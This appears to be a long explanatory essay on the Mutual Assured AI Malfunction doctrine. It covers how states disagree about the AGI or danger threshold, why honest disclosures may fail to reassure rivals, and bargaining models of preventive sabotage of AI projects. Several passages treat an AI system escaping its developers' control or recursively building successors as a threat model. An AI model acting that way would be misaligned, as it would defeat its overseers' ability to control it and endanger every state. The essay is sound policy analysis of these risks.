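# Disagreement over where the AGI threshold lies and what it does to reassurance between states

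## Why a threat of preventive sabotage needs a recognizable danger point

Preventive sabotage means damaging a rival state's artificial intelligence (AI) project before it yields a capability that the attacker fears. Since 2025, several strategists have argued that great powers will threaten such attacks, and may carry them out, because they expect very capable AI to upset the balance of power. Whether the threat keeps the peace depends partly on when states consider a rival's project dangerous enough to attack. States that disagree about this point can misread each other, and a state that reports its progress honestly may still fail to reassure anyone.

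### What states might fear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but definitions differ and there is no agreed test for it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires this only in most cognitive tasks, and notes that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. The threshold is hard to define partly because AI ability is uneven. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which set out the main doctrine of preventive sabotage, points out that AI might automate much of the economy before it could fold clothes, and concludes that AGI has no clear finish line.

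Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, perhaps, as Rendall and colleagues put it, by as much as humans exceed frogs or fieldmice. But the White House's executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (29 September 2026) now directs US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. That meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the term as US officials now use it doesn't indicate any level of capability.

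Automated AI research means AI systems developing their successors with little or no human direction. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from present practice, in which AI assists human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They consider this a path to superintelligence and expect that a state running it at full speed would probably lose control of it. AI research is only one occupation, so a state could fear its automation by a rival whose systems still fell well short of AGI.

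A decisive military edge is a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could not resist effectively. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from a lesser advantage that would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. A decisive edge would upend the nuclear balance, for instance by exposing hidden submarines or perfecting missile defence. Analysts dispute whether AI could deliver this. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and others who expect espionage to erase any lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state which loses control of its AI has no edge. Rendall and colleagues also warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

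### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that deliberately echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. All states capable of such sabotage threaten one another with it, though the paper is mainly about the United States and China. The argument is that if one state builds AI far beyond everyone else's, it will either lose control of the system, which would endanger every state, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whichever outcome it thinks is more likely.

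It also has reason to act before the project is complete, because afterwards it may have no means left. Nuclear deterrence allows more patience: a state that suffers a first strike can still hit back with the weapons that survive, and both sides know it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast into a formula. Let V be the value of a successful first strike, π the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from nuclear war if it fails to, and I a cost that the attacker bears either way. The attacker is indifferent between striking and waiting when

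πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

A strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds V*. Suppose, for illustration, that D is 100 and I is 1. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must exceed 102. With one chance in ten, it must exceed 910, and as retaliation becomes certain, the threshold grows without limit. The paper's model of an AGI race has no such deterrent. The first state to obtain an AGI that it controls dominates the other in every field, so no second strike follows, and the prize for which a state would deploy AGI no longer depends on D, the severity of the disaster it expects. This result depends on the assumption of total dominance, which Fearon and others reject. But a government that accepts the assumption has little reason to let a rival finish building an AGI.

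Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) draw the same distinction in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the doctrine. MAD rests on retaliation, while MAIM rests on preemption, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. MAIM does not require the victim to learn who carried out the sabotage, because the prospect of losing the project is enough to deter.

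Under MAD the trigger is an attack, which both sides would recognize (false alarms aside), whereas under MAIM it is one government's judgement about another's unfinished work. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. The state under threat therefore needs to know at what point a rival would come to believe this.

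### What a danger point adds to the threat

A state's danger point is the level or activity at which it would consider sabotaging a rival's AI project. Each state has its own danger point, which becomes a red line once the state announces it to its rival. Possible danger points include AGI, automated AI research and a decisive military edge.

A threat steers behaviour only if its target can tell what would trigger it and gains something by stopping short. Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues have objected that MAIM gives the target nothing to gain. A state that halts its AI development in response to the threat loses essentially as much as one that is sabotaged, because it loses the programme in both cases. This objection is strongest when there is no recognizable danger point. A state whose rival might attack any advanced AI programme gains nothing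 from restraint, and may as well race or hide. But if the rival would attack only a particular activity, the state can keep everything short of it, which may be most of what it wanted. Hendrycks and Khoja answer partly along these lines. They would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all automated AI research, so that the threatened state turns to safer ones. The original paper likewise urges states to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

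It is less clear how sharp the line must be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says openly that parties may act against a state that develops superintelligence, because clarity about incentives makes deterrence work better. Hendrycks and Khoja think that ambiguity can work too. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a threat to sabotage a project on reaching "AGI" would mean too little to shape anyone's expectations. Too much precision can also be a problem. Participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026)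 observed that the more exactly a red line is defined, say as a score on a particular test, the less closely it tracks the risk that motivated it.

A recognizable danger point need not be precise, but both states must be able to tell, in most cases, which side of it a programme is on. The cyberattack example understates the problems with a vague line, because a state loses little by staying away from foreign power grids altogether. A state that develops AI has commercial and military reasons to go as far as it safely can, and it will want to show its rival that it has stopped short of the line. A vague line may help the state that makes the threat, but it leaves the other state with no clear way to show this.

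### Reassurance and the disclosure of distance

Reassurance means convincing a rival that one's programme does not now threaten it, so that it has no reason to attack. States often pursue it through confidence-building measures, which let each side learn enough about the other's conduct to avoid a clash caused by error. Examples include crisis hotlines and the Open Skies Treaty, which provided for unarmed observation flights. Hendrycks and colleagues describe these flights as a way to demonstrate that neither side was hiding missile deployments. In a modest step of this kind for AI, the United States and China have agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue around it should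 "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Neither government would learn from incident alerts alone how close the other has come to a capability that it fears.

Promises of good behaviour will not reassure a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Intentions can change, and nobody could hold a state with a decisive military edge to its word. A state can instead offer evidence that it cannot yet do what its rival fears and will not be able to for some time.

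Such a disclosure of distance gives the programme's current position, p, the threshold that supposedly matters, T, and the gap between them, T − p. It may express the gap in months, in computing power, or as a list of things the systems still cannot do. But the rival has its own danger point, R, and wants to know R − p.

If R and T coincide, the stated gap is the distance the rival wants to know. If they differ but the state has disclosed p on a scale the rival also uses, the rival can calculate the distance from p to R itself. It can also take some comfort if it knows that R lies beyond T, since a programme far from T is even further from R. But if the state gives only the gap, or if the two thresholds measure different things, the rival may be unable to work out one distance from the other.

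This last situation can easily arise with AI, because AGI requires broad ability, while automated AI research requires skill in only one line of work. Suppose state A truthfully announces that its systems are far from AGI, since they still fail at many kinds of ordinary cognitive work. State B cares little about AGI but fears automated AI research. A's announcement would be true whether its systems were months from designing their successors unaided or nowhere near it. So although B believes the announcement, and inspectors could confirm it, B still does not know how close A is to automating AI research.

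The announcement might even do harm. B could mistake "far from AGI" for "far from danger" and relax while A crosses the threshold B cares about. Or B could grow more suspicious, wondering why A chose to report on a threshold it was so far from reaching.

This problem has a partial solution. Suppose A says that it is five years from AGI, and B thinks that automated AI research would produce AGI within months. B could then infer that A does not expect to automate its research soon, but only if A shares B's view of how quickly automated research would lead to AGI. If A expects that process to be slow, it can honestly forecast five years to AGI even when it is about to automate its research.

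### Disagreement, uncertainty and disbelief

The problem between A and B is threshold disagreement, meaning that the two states place the danger point differently. Each may know exactly what it would attack. In principle, they can resolve the disagreement by talking. They could settle on a common threshold, or A could learn what B fears and report on that instead.

Threshold uncertainty means that nobody knows where the danger point lies. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, has argued that automated AI research could run its course in days to weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years before superintelligence. Two governments could agree to treat automated AI research as the line and still not know whether it left them time to act. They could not learn this by negotiating, although negotiation might lead them to choose an earlier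 line that left more time.

A rival may also understand a disclosure but doubt that it is true. Verification addresses this doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it as methods for finding out whether an actor complies with agreed obligations, and they count it as a central means of building confidence in treaties. Under this definition, the parties must already have agreed on what to check. If A and B disagree about where the AGI threshold lies, even a flawless inspection of A's claim about AGI would leave B no more reassured.

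When nobody knows at what point AI development becomes dangerous, two governments will often guess differently. They may also assess the same programme differently. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if the main states already share some basic beliefs, chiefly that their adversaries regard AI development beyond a certain point as extremely dangerous or as decisive. A government that does not know its adversaries see it this way may provoke an attack without realising it.

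The subject here is disagreement over the threshold, so uncertainty and disbelief matter only where they worsen that disagreement or hinder a remedy. The first question to test against the evidence is whether disagreement over the danger point defeats reassurance, or whether a rival can find what it needs in a disclosure built around someone else's threshold. The second is whether states that fear different things can agree on a common threshold.

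## What doctrines and governments name as the danger point

Strategists have proposed several danger points since the MAIM doctrine appeared in March 2025. They disagree about how early the danger point should be set and whether it should be defined by a programme's activities, its systems' capabilities, the chips it needs, or the power it would give its owner. Most references to the American and Chinese governments in this debate are other people's predictions about them.

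### Automated AI research as the trigger

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the trigger broadly in their paper setting out MAIM. In the abstract they call it an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", and they later warn that states will not sit by while a rival races toward a "strategic monopoly". Hendrycks used similar language the same month in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. These phrases describe an intention or an outcome. A foreign intelligence service would struggle to observe the intention, and by the time it observed the outcome, it would probably be too late to act.

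Hendrycks soon became more specific, writing on X that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research would be "an example red line". He expected such a project to take months and thought rivals could notice and disrupt it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting advanced AI development, quoted the post in *Refining MAIM*, a critique published on 11 April 2025. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja took the same position, writing that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves.

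Hendrycks and Khoja choose this activity for two reasons. First, it could turn a small lead into an enormous one. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Second, the state doing it could lose control, which would give even its allies cause for alarm. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most leading AI companies are planning for automated research. A government that respected the line would therefore have to stop its own companies from doing something they already intend to do.

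The appendix to the original paper rejects AGI as a guide and instead lists three "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The abstract links AI hackers and virologists to rogue actors who might use them to cause a catastrophe, so the first two capabilities have more to do with terrorism than with the balance of power. The third resembles Hendrycks's red line, but a laboratory could build a model able to design its successor and still keep human researchers in charge, in which case it would have the capability without engaging in the activity. A rival that feared the activity would want to know what was running in the data centres, while one more worried about the capability would want to see test results.

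Some defenders of MAIM also name a danger point that doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardens its projects against attack and dismisses demands for transparency would confirm its belligerent intentions, and that its rivals could then justifiably consider what to do next. A commenter defending the doctrine beneath Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* goes further, saying that a nation could threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. By the logic of preemption, a site that would soon be too well protected to sabotage could provoke an attack even if its models were mediocre.

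Other strategists recommend measures that would cross this line. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States should harden, conceal and disperse its AI infrastructure so that nobody can expect to gain by striking first. He regards this as stabilizing, because a state that feels secure has less reason to act in desperation. A Chinese government that took the commenter's view would see the same measures as preparation for a bid for dominance. American statements about how far the models were from AGI would not address that fear.

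### Earlier lines, and doubts that there is a line

MIRI judges a red line by three conditions. A state must be unable to reach the feared result without crossing the line, its rival must be able to monitor whether it has crossed, and the line must be easy to communicate. MIRI thinks that automated AI research would be a hard line to monitor, partly because it comes so late. Even if the process were slower than Abecassis fears, a state that waited for it would be reacting at the last possible moment, because the step from acceptable uses, such as autonomous software development, to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal might be very short. A programme could also approach the line in small steps.

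MIRI finds that drawing the line at the ability to automate research, before anyone uses that ability, creates new problems. Skill at AI research tends to come with general skill at programming, so a developer can advance toward the line without aiming at it. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, even in a narrow field. A finished model may also gain abilities later, through further training or software that lets it carry out longer tasks, so a reassuring test result can go out of date. A foreign government would have to follow all this from a distance. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (August 2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, likewise argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the doctrine assumes.

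MIRI would therefore move the line back to the inputs, either the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI development requires. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an earlier version of this idea in *TIME* in 2023, calling for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI accepts that such a regime would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay some of its benefits, a trade-off discussed in a later section. The position of the line matters more for reassurance, because data centres that can train frontier models already exist. A government that adopted MIRI's line today might find that its rival had already crossed it. The rival would then have to give something up to offer reassurance, because it could not do so by disclosing its distance from the line.

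This would also require a large change in what governments consider acceptable. Wildeford and Delaney, writing as researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, point out that states now treat training AI as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. They argue that for MAIM to work, governments would have to start regarding frontier training runs or large data centres as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as security officials come to understand the stakes.

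Several RAND researchers doubt that anyone can locate the danger point. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 13 March 2025), a commentary on the MAIM paper, argues that states would find it so hard to tell when the critical moment had arrived that each would scrutinize the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". In his later essay, Mazarr sees "no obvious threshold" for an attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand incremental steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks many of its advantages will take years to have practical effects because someone must still validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. If he is right, no single moment will give one state the chance to dominate the rest.

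Mazarr's argument would be reassuring if both governments accepted it. He acknowledges that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a state expecting a sudden advantage might still be tempted to attack. The danger point depends on what a government would do, so it can exist even where the technology has no corresponding threshold. If one government expected a sudden advantage and the other expected gradual gains, their disagreement would be worse than a dispute over where the danger point lies, because the second government would not know there was one to avoid.

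RAND's own publications differ widely on where the danger point lies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller describe an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Like Mazarr, they want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, but the fear they are responding to centers on a single threshold. The papers collected in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which RAND helped to commission, differ on whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

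### Absolute level and relative gap

Wildeford and Delaney also question the premise that superintelligence would bring world domination. They argue that AI may improve without a sudden jump, in which case no country would gain a large lead. At the time of writing, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. They add that a rival could erase a lead by stealing the leader's models, and that nuclear powers could protect their arsenals well enough to retain a credible second strike. The points about gradual progress and theft concern the size of the lead, and would hold however capable the leading system became.

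In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that there is no discrete threshold for superintelligence that would make the United States supreme if it arrived a week before China; "the gap in capabilities is what counts". He thinks China would be unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its systems always remained nearly as good as American ones. The commenter who defends MAIM agrees and sees no conflict with the original paper, which predicts that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

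This is a different kind of danger point from automated AI research or AGI. In the notation of the previous section, p is the position of state A's programme and R is the danger point of its rival, state B. Let q be the position of B's own programme and G the largest lead that B will tolerate. If B fears an absolute level of capability, R is a fixed number and the danger begins when p ≥ R. If B fears a relative gap, the danger begins when

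p − q ≥ G, which is the same as p ≥ q + G.

B's danger point is then q + G, and it moves as B's own programme advances or falls back.

The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same programme. Suppose that both states measure capability on a common scale, that the absolute danger point is 80, and that the largest tolerable lead is 15. If A stands at 85 and B at 82, A has passed the danger point but leads by only 3. B would consider sabotage if it feared high capability as such, but not if it feared only being left behind. Now suppose that A stands at 60 and B at 40. A is 20 points below the danger point, but its lead is already larger than B will accept. A could truthfully announce that it was far from the danger point, and B would still have reason to attack.

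Proponents of MAIM can defend an absolute red line even though they fear a relative gap, because they expect automated research to widen the gap. The commenter beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay explains that if development accelerates, a small gap in time may become a large gap in capability. Suppose one state leads by six months and automated research makes progress ten times faster, the rate that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example. After six months of automated research, the leader has made five years of progress at the old pace. The follower has only just reached the point where the leader began to automate, so it is now five years behind at that pace. Automated research is therefore a warning sign of a gap that has yet to open. It would be a poor warning sign if both states automated their research at about the same time, or if automation sped up progress very little.

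A relative danger point makes disclosure harder for the state that wants to reassure. B knows its own position and tolerance, so it can work out how safe it is once A discloses p on a shared scale. But A can't tell whether it is close to provoking an attack unless it also knows q and G, and B may prefer to keep both secret. The line can also move without any action by A. If an accident or chip shortage sets B's programme back, q falls, and an American or Chinese project that was tolerable last month may become intolerable. On this view, A could sometimes reassure B by letting it catch up. The commenter describes stealing a rival's model as arguably a mild form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap.

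Different rivals will also have different danger points for the same project. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. A lead that China could tolerate might therefore be too large for Russia. Nuclear policy offers a precedent for lines that vary by state. Wildeford and Delaney observe in a footnote that the recognized nuclear powers are allowed to possess nuclear weapons, so the line for them is launching one, while for other states it is building one.

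Even two states that cared only about the gap might measure it differently. Delaney points out that China's shortage of computing power could leave it uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States. The two states would then be level in model quality, but the United States would be far ahead in the amount of work its models could do. A disclosure about model quality might therefore reassure the state that issued it more than the state that received it.

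The relative view does not account for loss of control. Delaney notes that a superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than American domination. Parity might calm a government's fear of domination, but it would leave both states with the same risk of losing control. A government with both fears would therefore have an absolute danger point as well as a relative one, and it would act on whichever came first.

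### What is known about Washington and Beijing

Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney, and Mazarr all argue at length about what the two governments might attack, but none of them cites a statement in which either government names the point at which it would sabotage a rival's AI project. In April 2025, MIRI asked why threats and sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress were not already visible, apart from export controls. Either government may still have a danger point that it keeps private, or may discover one only in a crisis.

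The official American red line cited in this literature protects AI projects rather than limiting them. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney note that this warning could conceivably cover a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project. The warning shows that Washington is willing to announce a line in general terms when it wants to deter something, but it concerns attacks on the United States and does not indicate which foreign AI programme Washington would regard as intolerable.

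American officials have heard AGI described mainly as a source of sudden military advantage. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). According to the newspaper, researchers at RAND and similar bodies use "AGI" to mean a system that outperforms human abilities. Mitre spoke as an expert witness, so his words do not commit the government. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a 2024 proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a Manhattan Project to build very advanced AI. This is also a recommendation, not government policy. It treats advanced AI as a prize for the United States to win and leaves open how Washington would respond if China were about to win it.

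A RAND exercise suggests that the definition of AGI could affect what officials decide. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what each participant meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first state to build it a decisive head start recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. If advisers to one government can diverge this much after hearing the same scenario, a rival will find it hard to predict that government's danger point from the word "AGI" alone. The new official term, "Super Intelligence", does not help either, because it specifies no level of capability.

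The evidence about Beijing is more indirect, since it comes from American and other outside readings of Chinese opinion. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official perceptions agree that, for now, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They view the competition as gradual and consider the application and spread of AI as important as the raw ability of the models. They also think that open-source models, though less powerful, have long-term advantages in winning global influence over AI. Delaney adds that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. All these views could change quickly.

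Delaney gives a probability of about 70 per cent that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Given that expectation, he puts the chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months at about 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at another 60 per cent. The probability of the whole sequence is therefore about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they separate whether Beijing would fear American superintelligence from whether it would act on that fear.

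If the reports about Chinese opinion are accurate, the two countries may disagree about how AI will confer an advantage as well as where the AGI threshold lies. An American official who expects a wonder weapon would want to know how far China is from AGI. A Chinese official who expects a long contest over the use of AI would find little reassurance in an estimate of how far the United States is from AGI, because it would give almost no indication of who was winning in factories, laboratories or export markets.

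The table below lists the danger points in this debate, all of which come from analysts or commentators. Mitre, Frelinger and Mueller describe AGI as something states may fear, but do not propose attacking a rival that reaches it.

| Danger point | Who names it | Feared result | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fleet of AIs doing fully automated AI research | Hendrycks and Khoja | One state leaps ahead to superintelligence, or loses control of it | Activity |
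| The ability to do AI research autonomously | Hendrycks and colleagues | The same | Capability |
| Highly sophisticated cyberattack; expert-level virology | Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue actors cause a catastrophe | Capability |
| AGI | Mitre, in The Washington Times; Frelinger and Mueller | The first state to build it gains a sudden or lasting advantage | Capability |
| A large lead over the rival | Delaney | The state that is behind ceases to be a great power | Capability, relative to the rival's |
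| Advanced chip fabrication or concentrated computing power | MIRI | Smarter-than-human AI arrives too fast for anyone to stop it | Input |
| A large underground data centre | A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney | Rivals can no longer disrupt the project | Input |
| A strategic monopoly | Hendrycks and colleagues | One state dominates all others | Effect |

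## What formal models say about disclosure when the threshold is disputed

Political scientists have long modelled a state's choice between attacking a rising rival now and waiting. Few of these models concern AI, and most assume that both states would recognize the dangerous event, such as the completion of a nuclear weapon. A simple example with invented numbers helps show what changes when that assumption fails.

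### An illustration

Suppose states A and B both measure A's AI programme on a scale from 0 to 100. A discloses that it stands at 30, give or take 10. B believes the report and treats every value from 20 to 40 as equally likely. Sabotage would always work, but it would cost B 20 in retaliation and diplomatic damage. If B holds off and A has already reached B's danger point, B loses 100. B therefore attacks if

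(chance that A has reached the danger point) × 100 > 20,

which means that it attacks if the chance exceeds 20 per cent.

If B's danger point is 80, the chance is zero and B does nothing. If it is 35, a quarter of the range from 20 to 40 lies above it, so the chance is 25 per cent and B attacks. A has made the same honest report in both cases, and B has believed it. More generally, if A reports position m with error e, the chance that it has reached danger point R is

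(m + e − R) / 2e,

or 0 or 1 where the formula gives a value outside that range. With these costs, B holds off only if R is at least m + 0.6e, which here is 36.

An obvious remedy is to measure A's programme more precisely. The table shows what happens if A still reports 30 but the error shrinks from 10 to 2.

| B's danger point | Chance with an error of 10 | B's choice | Chance with an error of 2 | B's choice |
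|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 60% | Attack | 100% | Attack |
| 35 | 25% | Attack | 0% | Hold off |
| 80 | 0% | Hold off | 0% | Hold off |

A more precise measurement prevents an attack if B's danger point is 35. If the danger point is 28, precision makes B surer that A has passed it. B's decision stays the same, because a 60 per cent chance was already enough, but the added certainty could change the decision of a state for which sabotage cost 70 instead of 20. Better measurement can also provoke an attack by moving the estimate. Suppose B's danger point is 37. On the original report, there is a 15 per cent chance that A has passed it, and B holds off. Inspectors then find that A stands at 38, give or take 2, which is consistent with A's report. The chance rises to 75 per cent and B attacks.

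A usually won't know B's danger point. If A thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 25 to 85, the original report fails whenever the point is below 36, a risk of about 18 per cent. Cutting the error to 2 lowers the risk to about 10 per cent. Even perfect measurement leaves a risk of about 8 per cent, because A has already passed B's danger point if it lies between 25 and 30. Inspection can't remove this remaining risk; A would have to pull back, or B would have to accept a later line.

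So far A has reported its position on a scale that B shares. Suppose instead that A says only how far it is from AGI: 50 points, give or take 10. A places AGI at 80, which puts A at about 30, but B places AGI at 90 and infers that A is at about 40. If B's danger point is 45, B sees a 25 per cent chance that A has reached it and attacks, although A's true range stops at 40. The opposite error is also possible. If B places AGI at 60, it infers that A is at about 10. With a danger point of 35, B is then reassured, although the full report would have led it to attack.

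A therefore needs to know roughly where B's danger point lies, and to report in units that B can compare with it. A shared definition of AGI would help B make that comparison, but so would a raw position or a note that A defines AGI as 80. If A learned that B's danger point was 33, it would know that its present report was too vague and that a more precise one would work. If the point was 28, A would know it had to negotiate, because no report would help.

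### Why a state may misstate its danger point

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why asking B where its danger point lies may get A a worthless answer. In his model, A changes the status quo in its own favour without asking, and B either accepts the change or fights. If A knows how much B will bear, it takes exactly that much and B accepts. If A doesn't know, taking more would bring it a larger gain but make war more likely. Unless war would be very harmful to A, A's best choice carries some risk of war.

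The same trade-off arises when A decides how far to develop its AI. Suppose that A still thinks B's danger point could be anywhere from 25 to 85, that B can see A's position exactly, and that each point of progress is worth 1 to A. If A stops at 25, it keeps 25 for certain. If it goes on to 42.5, it runs a 29 per cent risk of losing the whole programme to sabotage, but its expected gain is about 30, the highest available. A would stop at 25 only if it stood to lose at least another 35 in an attack, on top of the programme itself.

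Now suppose B can announce its danger point before A decides. If A believed the announcement, B would do best to name a low number whatever the truth, because A would then stop sooner. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves that when talk has no direct effect on either side's payoffs and A doesn't choose at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without the announcement. He finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had reason to expect such warnings whether or not Russia meant to fight. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Wildeford and Delaney fear a similar failure over AI, in which China threatens sabotage and the United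 States thinks it is bluffing.

States may also want to seem less willing to fight than they are, either to keep the advantage of surprise or to avoid looking like the aggressor. According to Fearon, the German chancellor in 1914 avoided asking directly what Britain would do, partly because he did not want to reveal how firmly he backed Austria. A government preparing to sabotage a rival's data centres might likewise name a later danger point than the one it believes in, or name none. A government that did not want to hold its own companies to that limit might do the same.

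An announcement is more credible if it has consequences that a bluffing state would be reluctant to accept. Fearon lists methods such as mobilizing troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. He warns that such signals can raise the risk of war. For AI, a government could apply the limit it announces for others to its own programme. A state that exaggerated how early the danger begins would then have to stop its own work at that point.

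The result about cheap talk also assumes that A wants to go as far as B will let it. If A fears losing control of its systems as much as B does, it has its own reasons to stop, and B gains less by exaggerating. Fearon thinks two states whose only problem is coordination should be able to solve it by talking. Governments might therefore be more honest about the point at which AI could escape control than about the point at which it would give a military advantage.

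Governments may disagree about where the threshold lies even when they are honest with each other. Fearon notes that rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any lasting disagreement must come from hidden information or from the limits of human reasoning about a complicated world. He suspects that those limits may be the more important cause of disagreements about relative power. A rational leader whose opponent takes a tough stand in a crisis ought to wonder whether the opponent is stronger than expected, but Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way. If officials are as slow to revise their views about AI, two governments could exchange all their test results and still disagree widely about the threshold.

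### When both states know everything

Disclosure can also fail when nothing is hidden and nobody disagrees. Fearon considers a state A that is about to become stronger and cannot bind itself not to exploit its new strength. Let w₁ be A's chance of winning a war now and w₂ its chance in every later period. Let δ be the weight that B gives to each period relative to the one before, and C the cost of war to B, in units where the stakes are worth 1 per period. B attacks now if

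δw₂ − w₁ > C(1 − δ)².

If δ is 0.9, C is 0.5 and w₁ is 50 per cent, fighting now is worth 4.5 to B. If A's chance of winning will rise only to 55 per cent, B can get 4.6 by waiting, provided that A concedes everything in the first period, so a peaceful bargain is possible. If A's chance will rise to 90 per cent, even that concession leaves B with only 1.45, so B attacks. B does this because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, even if it does not expect A to attack it later.

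If state A tries to reassure its rival B by disclosing that it is still far from the threshold of a decisive capability, B also learns that A is still weak. If B expects A to reach the threshold quickly and doubts that it will have another good opportunity to act, the disclosure may persuade B to attack now. A's distance from the threshold reassures B only if B expects A to stop or expects to have time to act later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

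*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several kinds of war to a large, rapid shift in power that the states cannot bargain around. It also shows that learning more about a rival can bring war closer. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made a series of concessions. As it became more confident that it could not satisfy him, it grew more willing to fight. The same could happen between two AI powers if A will not stop before a capability level of 60 and B will not tolerate anything above 50. Vagueness about these limits may postpone the conflict, while a candid exchange would reveal it. The exchange could still be worth having if it came early enough for one side to change its plans.

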